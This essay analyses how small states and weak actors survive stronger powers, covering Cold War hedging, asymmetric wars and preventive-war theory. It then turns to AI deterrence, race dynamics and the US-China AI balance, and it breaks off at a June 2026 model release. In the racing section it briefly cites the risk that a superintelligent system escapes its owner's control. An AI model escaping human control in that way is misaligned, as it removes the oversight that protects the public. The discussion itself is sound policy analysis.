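Cambodia could not keep its allegiance ambiguous during the Vietnam War. Its ruler, Norodom Sihanouk, took aid from both sides in the Cold War and tried to stay out of the fighting. He broke off American aid in 1963 and let Vietnamese communist forces use bases and supply routes in Cambodia. When he moved back towards the United States in 1969, it was already secretly bombing those bases. Cambodian politicians and officers overthrew him in 1970, and a civil war followed. The Khmer Rouge, a communist movement, won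 the war in 1975 and then caused the deaths of between 1.5 and 2 million people. Sihanouk's choices were only one of the causes. Both sides wanted to use Cambodian land, and he could not satisfy one without angering the other.

A clear threat can also end hedging. The Philippines is an American ally, but from 2016 President Rodrigo Duterte courted China and played down a legal ruling against Chinese claims at sea. Chinese ships kept pressing into waters the Philippines claims. In 2023 Duterte's successor gave American forces access to four more bases.

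Even successful hedging has drawbacks, because a state that makes no firm commitment gets none in return. Singapore, for example, conscripts its young men for two years and spends about 3% of its income on defence. Rival powers may also demand more exclusive ties. In a trade agreement signed with the United States in October 2025, Malaysia agreed to match some American trade restrictions on other countries.

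The rivals could also settle their quarrel. If they agreed to divide a region between them, a hedging state there would lose most of its bargaining power, even if its own army and economy were unchanged.

### Skill, unity and usefulness

Scholars of small states have looked for advantages that ordinary measures of power miss. Fox's 1959 study, *The Power of Small States*, compared the wartime diplomacy of Turkey, Finland, Norway, Sweden and Spain. Governments did best when they convinced each side that it would lose more than it gained by using force. They also tended to lean towards whichever side was winning rather than balance against it. Sweden let German troops cross its territory when Germany was strong and ended most of that traffic in 1943.

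In *Small States in World Markets* (1985), the political scientist Peter Katzenstein explained how small European countries coped with an economy they could not control. Because they depended heavily on trade, employers, unions and governments learned to compromise and shared the cost of adjusting. Such cooperation may also make a country harder to divide from outside. In 1940 Germany pressed Switzerland to dismiss newspaper editors who criticised it. The Swiss refused, and that November their government banned a Swiss Nazi party.

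Tom Long, in *A Small State's Guide to Influence in World Politics* (2022), adds that the outcome depends on the issue. A small state has more room when the great power cares little about a dispute or when officials inside the great power disagree. It may also control something the great power needs, such as a base or a canal, or find political allies inside that power. Panama used international sympathy and disagreements within the United States to win a 1977 treaty that returned the Panama Canal.

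E-International Relations' *Small State Diplomacy* cites Switzerland and the Nordic countries as proof of what skilled diplomacy can do. But two Nordic countries, Denmark and Norway, fell to Germany in 1940. By September 1941, Germany had invaded seven European states that were neutral when the war began, the Soviet Union had attacked or annexed four more, and Britain had occupied Iceland. Sweden, Switzerland, Ireland, Portugal, Spain and Turkey escaped invasion. Anyone who studied only those six would think neutrality much safer than it was.

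Selection also makes skill hard to judge. Even if all six survivors bargained well, that is weak evidence that skill saved them unless most of the twelve others bargained badly. Belgium, one of the twelve, bargained well. It had a large army and guarantees from three great powers, and its new policy had won broad support in a divided parliament. Nickels (2025) compares Sweden and Switzerland with Czechoslovakia and Romania and finds that Sweden came closest to deterring Germany. He credits its balanced trade, but also its position away from the main fighting.

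Accounts of small states that survived can also understate their losses. The publisher's summary of Fox's book lists Finland among the countries that "emerged virtually unscathed" from the war, although Finland lost a tenth of its land and some 90,000 of its people. Skill probably helps when a great power is undecided about using force, but there is little evidence that it can save a state whose land a great power considers essential.

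Neutrality, Finlandization and hedging all depend on the same conditions:

- **A border.** Other governments must be able to see when an army has crossed it, and the small state needs somewhere to make its own rules.
- **A government able to bargain.** It has to make promises, keep them at home and refuse demands that would leave it unable to refuse the next one.
- **Something the strong want.** This could be a rail route, a port or a quiet frontier, provided that conquest would destroy it or cost more than it is worth.
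- **Usually, a second strong power.** Hedging is impossible without one. Finland relied on one less directly, because a Soviet occupation might have pushed neutral Sweden into NATO.

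## How do weak actors win wars against strong ones?

Finland lost its war with the Soviet Union in 1940, but its resistance made further conquest look likely to bring heavy losses. Other weak states and movements have made a much stronger enemy give up. Scholars call a war asymmetric when one side has far greater material resources than the other.

France held Indochina for more than sixty years with a local army of about 15,000. After the Vietnamese took up arms in 1946, France sent nearly 200,000 troops, but it lost and left in 1954. Mack (1975), in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, attributed such defeats to a difference in what each side had at stake. The Vietnamese could never invade France, so the war was optional for France, which would be safe even if it lost, but vital to the Vietnamese.

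A government fighting an optional war has to compete for money and soldiers with everything else its people want. As losses mount, taxpayers, conscripts and rival politicians ask why they should bear them. Moral objections also grow, because people question brutal methods more readily when their own survival is not in danger. The weaker side can therefore win without destroying the enemy's army. At Dien Bien Phu in 1954, the Vietnamese defeated only about 3% of the French forces in Indochina, but the French government could not find the political support to send more troops.

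The strong side's decision to continue can be put in simple terms. Suppose victory is worth V, a year of fighting costs k, and each year brings a chance h of winning. Another year is worth fighting only if

h × V > k.

Suppose winning is worth 100 to the strong side, and its chance of winning in any given year is 5%. It should stop fighting once a year of war costs it more than 5. In Mack's account, winning is worth little to the strong side because its survival is not at stake, and the guerrillas keep raising the cost of the war. They also stay hidden, which keeps the strong side's yearly chance of winning low.

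Mack saw that some strong states have more at stake. The Soviet Union thought that losing Hungary in 1956 or Czechoslovakia in 1968 would threaten its security, and it quickly crushed resistance in both. Settlers are another exception, because the French in Algeria and the whites in Rhodesia stood to lose their whole position and wanted to fight on when the distant government was ready to leave.

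The argument's main weakness is that it doesn't explain change over time. Colonial wars were just as optional for European governments in the nineteenth century, when those governments usually won.

### Two centuries of unequal wars

In *How the Weak Win Wars*, Arreguín-Toft (2001) tested Mack's argument on wars since 1800. He measured each side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces, then halved the strong side's figure to account for its commitments elsewhere. A war counted as asymmetric if the strong side still led by at least five to one. Multiplying makes gaps look large, since a country with only 3.2 times its enemy's population and 3.2 times its troops would qualify.

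The stronger side won about 70% of these wars, but its win rate fell steadily over time. The first two columns of figures below come from Arreguín-Toft's later book of the same name. The last column comes from the article, which covers slightly fewer wars.

| Period | Wars | Won by the weaker side | Wars with opposite approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–49 | 34 | 11.8% | 5.9% |
| 1850–99 | 78 | 20.5% | 10.1% |
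| 1900–49 | 43 | 34.9% | 16.1% |
| 1950–99 | 43 | 51.2% | 22.2% |

Arreguín-Toft explains weak actors' victories by the strategies the two sides choose. A direct approach targets the enemy's armed forces, and an indirect one targets its will to fight. The weak side's indirect approach is guerrilla warfare, and the strong side's is what he calls barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war, mostly by attacking civilians. The strong side won 76% of the time when both sides used the same approach, but the weak side won 63% of the time when they used opposite approaches. Wars with opposite approaches also lasted longer, averaging 4.9 years instead of 2.7. Delay hurts the strong side because its leaders have usually promised a quick victory.

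Arreguín-Toft's explanation may be right about individual wars, but it explains little of the rise in weak-side victories. If the weak side had always won 24% of same-approach wars and 63% of opposite-approach wars, the increase in opposite approaches shown in the table would have raised its overall share of victories from about 26% to 33%. Its share actually rose from about 12% to 51%. The 63% figure is also based on only about two dozen wars. Some of the weak side's "wins" were really draws, because Arreguín-Toft counted stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the strong side.

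Lindley and Schildkraut found that states which started wars won more than 70% of them before 1900 but only about a third after 1945. Their figures are not limited to wars between unequal opponents, so the change seems to be broader than weak actors doing better against strong ones. Nationalism, cheap rifles and aid from Cold War rivals all probably helped the weak. The mix of wars may also have changed, since by 1950 the easiest conquests were long over.

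### What an army can learn from the people around it

In *Rage Against the Machines* (2009), Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson offered another explanation, based on 286 insurgencies since 1800. Governments defeated about four in five of them before the First World War and about two in five afterwards. Lyall and Wilson attributed most of the change to vehicles. A nineteenth-century army took its food from the countryside, so its soldiers dealt with local people every day and learned who they were. A modern army brings its own fuel and food and drives past the villages. It can't tell insurgents from bystanders, so it punishes the wrong people and makes enemies.

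Lyall and Wilson found that more mechanised armies, those with fewer soldiers per vehicle, lost to insurgents more often. Defeat was also more common when the insurgents had outside support or the army was a foreign occupier. They also compared two American divisions in Iraq in 2003–04. The 101st Airborne, which patrolled Mosul largely on foot, got better information than the heavily mechanised 4th Infantry Division around Tikrit. But Tikrit was Saddam Hussein's home region, and insurgents overran much of Mosul's police force within a year of the 101st's departure.

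Vehicles spread through the world's armies in the same decades as nationalism and anti-colonial movements, so it is hard to separate their effects. MacDonald (2013), in *Retribution Must Succeed Rebellion*, rejects explanations based on how armies are organised and looks to colonial rule for the origins of the decline. Newer data offer the theory little support. Mehrl (2023), in *Rage and the Machines*, expected mechanisation to affect the number of civilians killed in conflicts between 1989 and 2016, since it changes both an army's information and its firepower, but found no relationship. Van Wie and Jacob Walden, who studied American and British units as they rotated through Iraq, concluded that a force's actions matter as well as its vehicles. None of this refutes the simpler point that an army fighting hidden enemies needs somebody to tell it where they are.

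### Do democracies tire sooner?

Gil Merom argued in *How Democracies Lose Small Wars* (2003) that a democracy in such a war can save its soldiers' lives by using more brutality against the local population, or fight more carefully and lose more soldiers. Educated citizens object to both, and the state can't ignore them because it depends on society for recruits and money. Merom's main cases were France in Algeria and Israel in Lebanon.

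In 1957, French paratroopers broke the rebel network in Algiers, partly through torture. News of the torture helped turn French opinion against the war, and Algeria became independent in 1962 although the rebels had never regained the military initiative. Mack thought the French cared more about their own losses than about the suffering of Algerians.

Dictatorships have lost such wars too. Portugal's dictatorship fought in Africa from 1961 until its own officers overthrew it in 1974, and the Soviet Union left Afghanistan in 1989. Lyall compared democracies with similar autocracies in a 2010 article and found no sign that the democracies did worse. Democracies can also be patient. Britain spent twelve years defeating a small, isolated and unpopular guerrilla army in Malaya, according to *Bullets Not Ballots*, a book excerpt published by Army Times in 2021. Democracies can also hide a war from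 the public. American bombing created more refugees in Laos than in Vietnam, according to Mack, but caused much less controversy because the government kept reporters out.

Merom's argument better explains how a democracy is likely to lose, through protest and elections, than why strong states lose at all.

### Vietnam

The United States was about fifty times as strong as North Vietnam in 1965 by Arreguín-Toft's measure, but it never used more than a fraction of that strength. American troops in Vietnam peaked in 1968 at about a quarter of 1% of the American population.

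Arreguín-Toft treats Vietnam as several wars at once. The United States bombed the North from 1965 to 1968 but failed to break its will. It won nearly all the large battles against regular troops. It did badly against guerrillas in the South because its artillery and aircraft killed so many villagers. It then severely damaged the guerrillas' organisation through the Phoenix programme, which hunted down their local leaders. In the Tet offensive of early 1968, communist forces attacked cities all over the South and suffered very heavy losses. Arreguín-Toft judges that the North was militarily beaten by 1969, but the United States still withdrew.

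Public opinion is the usual explanation for the American defeat in Vietnam, and the timing fits. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who called the war a mistake rose from 24% in August 1965 to 53% three years later. About 58,000 Americans died in the war, many of them conscripts. But the United States kept fighting for more than four years after the Tet Offensive of early 1968, so public opinion limited the war but did not end it quickly.

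The other half of the explanation is the role of other countries. The Soviet Union and China supplied almost all of North Vietnam's heavy weapons, and China sent some 320,000 soldiers over several years to repair railways and man anti-aircraft guns. Troops and supplies went south by trails through Laos and Cambodia. The United States did not invade the North, partly because its leaders feared that doing so would bring China into the war, as had happened in Korea in 1950.

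The last two campaigns help to separate these causes. In 1972 the North's regular army invaded the South with tanks and artillery, and the South held on with the help of American bombers. In 1975 the army attacked again. By then guerrillas had worn down the Americans, and Congress had forbidden further American combat and cut aid to the South. The army took Saigon in under two months, ending the war. The North could not have mounted either attack without foreign weapons, and the second would quite possibly have failed like the first if American bombers had still been flying.

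### Afghanistan, and the price of winning

Afghanistan is a useful check because American losses there were much lower. About 2,400 American service members died in twenty years, fewer than thirty a year from 2015, and there was no draft and little protest. The Taliban had a sanctuary in Pakistan but no supplier like the Soviet Union. The United States could stay for two decades, but it had almost no prospect of victory because the government it supported never won enough loyalty to survive alone. When American forces left in 2021, the Afghan army collapsed within weeks. In the condition above, k was low, but h was close to zero.

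To say that the weak side won these wars is to say very little about how its people fared.

| War | Dead among the stronger side's troops | Dead in the country where they fought |
|---|---|---|
| France in Algeria, 1954–62 | About 25,000 | Several hundred thousand by most historians' estimates; 1.5 million by Algeria's |
| United States in Vietnam, 1965–73 | About 58,000 | Between 1 and 3 million Vietnamese by 1975 |
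| Soviet Union in Afghanistan, 1979–89 | About 15,000 | Around 1 million, with more than 5 million refugees |
| United States in Afghanistan, 2001–21 | About 2,400 | More than 170,000 |

The last column includes Vietnamese and Afghans who fought on the stronger side. The winners gained self-rule, or at least rule by their own countrymen, but with losses that a government concerned mainly with its people's safety might have refused to accept. Guerrilla war is especially hard on civilians because guerrillas don't defend towns and farms, which leaves their families within the enemy's reach.

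### When the strong accept no limits

Such a strategy works only if the enemy holds back. In March 1900, after Britain captured the Boer capital of Bloemfontein, the Boer commanders were closely divided over whether to fight on as guerrillas. Arreguín-Toft writes that faith in British restraint decided them in favor of fighting. The British then burned farms and put families in camps, where as many as 28,000 Boer women and children died. Many thousands of Black Africans died in separate camps. The Boers surrendered in 1902.

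Russia fought the Muslim peoples of the eastern Caucasus for almost thirty years, losing columns of soldiers to ambushes in the beech forests of Chechnya. It won in 1859 after cutting down much of the forest and bringing up heavy guns. In 1864 it ended another war in the western Caucasus by driving out most of the Circassians. Hundreds of thousands of people had to leave, and many died on the way to the Ottoman Empire.

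Research on violence against civilians has often left out colonial wars. In *Civilized Barbarism*, MacDonald examines 193 colonial wars between 1816 and 2003 and argues that colonial powers had their own incentives to harm civilians.

Arreguín-Toft thinks that barbarism can win a war but "invariably backfires" if the aim is lasting political control, which is too strong. Algeria fits his claim, and South Africa partly does, since Britain gave the Boers self-government within five years. But Sri Lanka's elected government destroyed the Tamil Tigers in 2009, in a final campaign that a United Nations panel said may have killed as many as 40,000 civilians, and it kept control of the territory. Russia also kept the Circassian coast, because it wanted the land and few Circassians were left to resist.

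### Which of these protections could AI remove?

In all these wars the strong side depended on soldiers who might die or refuse orders, locals who might withhold information, and voters who might object. AI and robots could reduce its dependence on each of these groups.

Machines have begun to replace soldiers in some attacks. In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade reported that it had captured a Russian position and its defenders using only flying drones and ground robots. Suppose victory is worth 100 and the chance of winning each year is 5%. Another year of fighting is then worth 5 on average, so it isn't worthwhile if losses are 8, but it is if machines reduce them to 2. Afghanistan suggests that reducing losses may only prolong a war unless the chance of winning also rises.

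Better surveillance could raise that chance because it partly replaces informants. The Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported in 2024 that a system called Lavender had used surveillance data to mark up to 37,000 Gazans as suspected militants, and that officers accepted an error rate of about 10%. Israel had watched Gaza closely for decades, so an invader of unfamiliar territory would start with much less information. Gaza's health ministry counted more than 60,000 Palestinian deaths in two years of war, and Hamas still controlled part of the territory in October 2025. Identifying suspected fighters did not make the population accept a new government.

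There is less evidence on occupiers whose forces reliably obey. In Vietnam, some American troops mutinied, deserted or murdered their officers. Robots would do none of these things unless they malfunctioned or somebody hacked them. But an occupier also has to search houses and run courts. When China built its surveillance system in Xinjiang in 2016 and 2017, it advertised nearly 100,000 security jobs in a year, so the cameras came with more police. Today's AI systems, however, could do much of the data sifting.

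In 2011, President Barack Obama's administration argued that its bombing of Libya did not need congressional approval under the law on military hostilities, partly because American forces faced little danger. In survey experiments published in 2015, James Walsh and Marcus Schulzke found Americans more willing to support an attack by drones than one by ground troops. Voters might still object to the enemy's suffering, but if Mack is right about Algeria, such objections were not the main reason France left.

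Machines can't so easily supply a working society. France could hold Indochina with such a small army before 1946 because most people obeyed and many worked for the colonial state. A conqueror who wants a country's factories, ports and hospitals to run still needs its people to turn up and do their jobs properly, and they can do them badly without fighting. Force can compel much of this work, as Germany showed in occupied France, but it takes supervisors who understand the work. This protection would weaken if AI and robots could do the work.

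## Is a shifting gap in power more dangerous than a large one?

A large but steady gap in power tends to leave the weaker side with poor terms, while a shifting gap can lead to war, even when both sides know that war will leave them worse off. If AI removes some of what protects weak actors today, the change will take time, and a state that expects to lose from it may fight before it is complete.

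### When a challenger catches up

Organski set out power transition theory in *World Politics* (1958). He thought one dominant state usually shapes the rules of international politics to suit itself and its friends. While its lead is clear, no other state can hope to overturn those rules by force. In his theory, war is most likely when a challenger that dislikes the rules has grown nearly as strong as the leader. Later researchers often take this to mean having at least 80% of the leader's resources. The theory resembles Hobbes's view that equals fight because each has some hope of winning, and it contradicts the idea that an even balance of power keeps the peace.

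Organski and Jacek Kugler tested the theory in *The War Ledger* (1980), using national income to measure power. They examined 20 pairings of leading states, each over about two decades. War broke out in five of the ten pairings in which one state was overtaking the other, and in none of the rest. Overtaking therefore seemed necessary but not sufficient for a major war. But ten cases is a very small sample, and pairings that fought in the same world war are not independent evidence.

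Lemke applied the theory to weaker states in *Regions of War and Peace* (2002), treating each region as a small system with its own leading power. Near-equality and dissatisfaction made war more likely there too, although Africa had fewer wars than the theory predicts. Dissatisfaction is hard to measure. Researchers often infer it from a state's alliances or rapid military build-up, but a state may choose allies or arm itself because it already expects to fight.

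The American political scientist Graham Allison made a similar idea famous as "Thucydides's Trap", after Thucydides's remark that Sparta went to war because it feared the growth of Athens. In *Destined for War* (2017), Allison listed 16 cases from the past 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. Twelve ended in war:

| Outcome | Allison's cases, with the ruling power first |
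|---|---|
| War | France and the Habsburgs; the Habsburgs and the Ottomans; the Habsburgs and Sweden; the Dutch Republic and England; France and Britain; Britain and France; France and Britain against Russia (1850s); France and Germany (1870); China and Russia against Japan; Britain and its allies against Germany (1914); the Soviet Union, France and Britain against Germany (1939); the United States and Japan (1941) |
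| No war | Portugal and Spain; Britain and the United States; the United States and the Soviet Union; Britain and France with Germany since the 1990s |

The list cannot show that shifts in power cause war, because it has no comparison group of rivals whose relative power stayed the same. Some of its cases also fit that claim poorly. Japan's economy in 1941 was less than a quarter the size of America's, and Japan attacked partly because an American oil embargo was about to cripple its navy.

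Whether a power transition occurred can also depend on how power is measured. The Soviet Union overtook the United States in the early 1970s on the Composite Index of National Capability, but never in national income. A researcher using the index could therefore count the later Cold War as a peaceful transition, while one using national income would find no transition.

### Why a declining state might fight now

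In 1914 Germany was gaining on Britain, but its generals worried more about Russia. That spring the chief of the general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, told the foreign minister that Russia would finish rearming in two or three years, and that Germany should fight while it could still win. He was proposing what scholars call a preventive war, which a state starts to stop a rival from growing stronger. In such a war the side losing its advantage attacks first, whereas Organski expected the challenger to attack first.

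Powell explained in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) why a rising state and its rival may fail to agree even when neither misjudges the other. A deal would require the rising state to keep to its terms after growing stronger, when it would have the power and the motive to take more.

Suppose two sides divide a prize worth 1 in every period, and each values the next period 0.9 times as much as the present one. Holding the whole prize permanently is then worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. A war reduces each side's payoff by 1 and gives the winner the prize permanently. The declining side would win today with probability 0.7, so fighting now is worth 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 to it.

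If the declining side's chance of victory will fall to 0.3 next period, the rising side will be able to get 6 by fighting then and will accept nothing less. That leaves the declining side at most 4, which is the 3 that its chance of victory is worth plus the 1 that the rising side saves by not fighting. Even if the rising side gives up the entire prize this period, waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 to the declining side. This is less than it expects from fighting now, so it fights.

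Fighting wastes 2 that the two sides could have shared. If the rising side promised the declining side 65% of the prize in every period, the declining side would get 6.5 instead of 6, and the rising side would get 3.5 instead of 2. But a period later the rising side could get 6 by fighting, so the declining side has no reason to believe the promise.

Slower change or a costlier war alters the result:

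| Declining side's chance of winning | Cost of war to each side | Value of fighting now | Most that waiting can be worth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.7 | 1 | 6 | 8.2 | A deal exists |
| Falls to 0.3 next period | 1 | 6 | 4.6 | War |
| Falls to 0.3 over four periods | 1 | 6 | 6.06 | A deal just about exists |
| Falls to 0.3 next period | 2 | 5 | 5.5 | A deal exists |

In the third row, the declining side can take the whole prize in each of the first four periods and 40% of it afterwards, which is slightly better than fighting. The total shift is the same in both rows, so the speed of the shift makes war unavoidable in the second row.

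A weak state that tries to catch up can face the same problem, as Poland did after its reforms of 1791.

### Why did the United States not attack first?

From 1945 to August 1949 only the United States had atomic weapons, and its leaders expected the Soviet Union to build them eventually. Some people argued for using or threatening force before that happened. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, wrote in 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war, if necessary, to make it accept international control.

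President Harry Truman never adopted the idea of preventive war. In 1950, after the American nuclear monopoly had ended, his advisers considered it in a major review of strategy and rejected it. Truman then said in a broadcast that Americans did not believe in "aggressive or preventive war".

In Powell's terms, the war would have brought heavy losses, with little chance of a quick victory. The United States had nine atomic bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948. A 1949 military study estimated that the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40% but would not by itself force a surrender. The Soviet army could meanwhile have overrun much of western Europe.

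American leaders also misjudged how soon their advantage would end. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb, the Central Intelligence Agency estimated that the Soviets would most likely have one in mid-1953.

Moral objections probably mattered too, and memories of Pearl Harbor made a surprise attack look shameful. But the United States could never have won easily, so its restraint is not evidence that moral objections alone would have prevented an attack.

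States have attacked nuclear programmes since then. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian sites in June 2025. None of the three countries attacked had nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

### Sabotage as deterrence

With AI, the leader might pull further ahead of a rival instead of losing its lead. Organski's theory implies that a clear leader would keep the peace once its lead was established. The commitment problem suggests that the danger comes earlier, while the rival can still try to prevent this.

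Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base a proposal on this danger in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They define superintelligence as AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. If one state were close to having it alone, they argue, its rivals would fear for their survival whether that state kept control of the system or lost it. The rivals would therefore sabotage the project, starting with spying and covert interference with the training of AI models and going as far as physical attacks on data centres. Because each state would expect sabotage, none would dare to seek dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They think it already describes how great powers would behave, and they want governments to make it more stable.

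Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the argument into three steps, with China as the rival and the United States as the leader. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China will sabotage the American effort and delay it by at least six months. He then gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down instead of risking a world war. Together, these estimates imply about a 25% chance that all three steps hold. They are only his judgement, but they show how an argument can probably be wrong even when each step is more likely than not.

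The first step depends partly on whether rivals can see each other's progress. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than the proposal assumes. A satellite can detect a large data centre but not a better training method. The Soviet bomb surprised the CIA even though nuclear programmes need mines, reactors and a test explosion.

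Rivals would also have to decide when to act, which is harder when AI improves in many small steps than when the trigger is as unmistakable as a nuclear attack. Delaney notes that a leader could add computing power so gradually that no single increase seemed to justify an attack. He also notes that vague limits can deter. Russia has reason to be careful even though it does not know exactly which incursion would lead NATO to shoot down one of its aircraft. But vague limits work better for discouraging provocations than for stopping a project whose owner thinks it is nearly finished.

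Escalation is the most serious problem with the proposal. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a 2026 essay for the research organisation RAND, argues that the United States and China would each need nuclear weapons to hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland. He also thinks the proposal rests on a misreading of the Cold War. Nuclear deterrence was stable because neither side could gain by striking first, but under the proposal stability would depend on both sides being ready to strike first. Delaney replies that China would probably begin with cyberattacks and minor sabotage, which would leave time to negotiate. But minor sabotage might not stop a determined leader.

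Sabotage can also lead a state to continue its programme in secret. After Israel destroyed Iraq's reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger and more secret effort to build a bomb.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to the critics that states will be tempted to sabotage dangerous projects anyway, so it is better to turn that impulse into stable deterrence. They are probably right about the temptation. But the objections about detection and escalation also apply to deliberate deterrence, and rivals who openly prepared to attack each other's data centres would have more reason to hide their own.

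### Does racing defeat itself?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from two assumptions behind the case for an American race to superintelligence: that the first state to get it will have a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. If both are true, China or Russia would have good reason to attack an American project before it succeeded. The United States could avoid an attack only if its rivals failed to see the danger, if it kept a huge project secret, or if the rivals thought they could win the race themselves. None of these conditions fits well with the claim that racing is a safe way to win.

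Katzke and Futerman add two dangers. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its owner if it escaped control, and whoever controlled it could use it against their own country's democracy. They conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does.

Suppose mutual restraint is worth 6 to each state, winning the race is worth 10, and any race has an even chance of ending in a disaster worth 0. Racing against a rival that holds back is worth only 5, so a state that trusts its rival should hold back. If the rival races, holding back might be worth 1, while joining in would be worth 2.5 if each had an equal chance of winning. If each state expects the other to race, both will race, although both would prefer mutual restraint. Without the risk of disaster, racing alone would be worth 10, and each state would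 race even if it trusted the other.

The argument is strong against anyone who holds both assumptions. However, a government that expects AI to bring a useful but limited advantage can compete for it without provoking a preventive attack, because its rivals have less to fear.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a model to show why the first assumption matters so much. A nuclear first strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π, where π is the chance of destroying the other side's weapons, D is the damage from retaliation and I is the cost of the attempt. If D is 100 and I is 1, an attacker with a 90% chance needs a prize worth about 12, and one with a 10% chance needs a prize worth 910. Under the model's assumptions, the loser of a race to human-level AI could not retaliate at all, so the threat of retaliation would not deter the leader.

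Fearon rejects that assumption in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. He argues that a state could use decoys, isolate its weapons from computer networks or smuggle bombs into an enemy's cities, and that no attacker could test a disarming strike under real conditions. If he is right, reaching advanced AI first would not let a state conquer a nuclear power, and states would have much less reason to start a preventive war. But Karl Mueller points out in the same volume that leaders act on what they believe, so a state could attack to prevent a disarming strike that was never possible.

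### Making the shift less frightening

Several writers in 2026 proposed ways to lower the risk of preventive war without threatening sabotage. Mazarr suggests that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and that each spread out and protect its own so that an attack would achieve little. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends resilience, along with ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. These measures would make attacks less useful, but hiding and protecting data centres could alarm a rival, because the rival would see less of what was happening and have fewer limited ways to respond.

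In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other states that it would not use a decisive lead to end their independence. One of their options is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern how American AI systems behave. They recognise that such promises face the commitment problem. In the example above, the rising side gains 2.5 by breaking its promise, so only a penalty larger than that would deter it. A state with an overwhelming lead might fear no penalty from abroad, and its own voters might not punish it for breaking a promise to an adversary. Its leaders, or their aims, could also change.

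But Patell and Guest think partial reassurance may be enough, because rivals will not be sure that a decisive lead is possible or that the United States will get one. In the example, waiting is worth at most 4.6 to the declining side if the shift comes and 8.2 if it does not, so that side should fight only if it thinks the shift is at least 61% likely. Reassurance therefore only has to bring its estimate below 61%.

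Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make preventive war less likely but also make them careless about losing control of AI. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research, but think this could change if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. They note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962.

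### A fast, hidden lead or a slow, visible one?

Experts disagree about whether fast or slow progress in AI is more dangerous. Sarah Kreps argues in the RAND volume that the main danger is a long, unclear approach to human-level AI, because states will misjudge one another. She would prefer quick progress that everyone can follow. Miles Brundage replies that speed itself leads companies and governments to neglect safety. Mazarr expects progress to be gradual and uneven, with no single moment when one side gains complete control, and thinks this will calm both sides.

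Much of this disagreement comes from treating speed and visibility as one thing:

| | Visible to rivals | Hidden from rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | They can catch up or renegotiate as they go | They may attack or race because of mistaken suspicions |
| Fast | They have the strongest reason to attack, if they still have time | They may learn of the lead only when they can no longer resist |

A lead is least dangerous when it grows slowly and visibly. In the worked example, spreading the same shift over four periods made a deal possible. Kreps is right that uncertainty is dangerous, but that is a reason to build a lead openly, not quickly.

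A fast, hidden lead is more dangerous, though not always because it causes war. Rivals cannot attack a project they do not know about, so the leader might win without a fight, and the other states would lose their chance to bargain. If they suspect a hidden project, they may attack without proof. Debs and Monteiro's *Known Unknowns* (2014) argues that when rivals can see an arms programme in time, the threat of attack usually deters it, so preventive wars arise mainly from uncertainty. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq partly over weapons programmes that Iraq no longer had.

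The immediate risk of war is probably highest when a lead is growing fast and rivals discover it while they can still stop it. Delaney similarly argues that if AI improves too quickly, China may not notice until it is too late, and that if it improves too slowly, the United States may never gain a decisive lead. If the improvement took months or a few years, China would have both a reason and the time to act.

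The fighting might begin in a third country, such as Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. Taiwan would face the danger Fazal found for buffer states, because each rival might fear that the other would gain control of Taiwan's factories first.

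## If AI makes one or two states far stronger, which protections still work?

In late 2026, American companies make the most capable AI systems, known as frontier AI. Chinese companies are some months behind and let anyone download many of their models. Segal reports in *The AI Balance of Power* that in May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's computing power in AI chip clusters, China had 15%, and all other countries combined had the remaining 10%. In 2024 the United States produced 40 notable AI models, China 15 and Europe three.

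Private companies own most of the American capacity. They and their investors put more than $109 billion into AI in 2024, while the federal government spent about $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. Segal warns that a company could itself cut off a weak state during a dispute over taxes or online content.

The United States still depends on other countries for its chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan makes most of those chips, and South Korea makes most of the fast memory they need. Each is a chokepoint, where one supplier could hold up everyone else. The Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and Britain are middle powers, meaning they have real economic or diplomatic weight but cannot match the United States or China.

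### The cut-off of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems.

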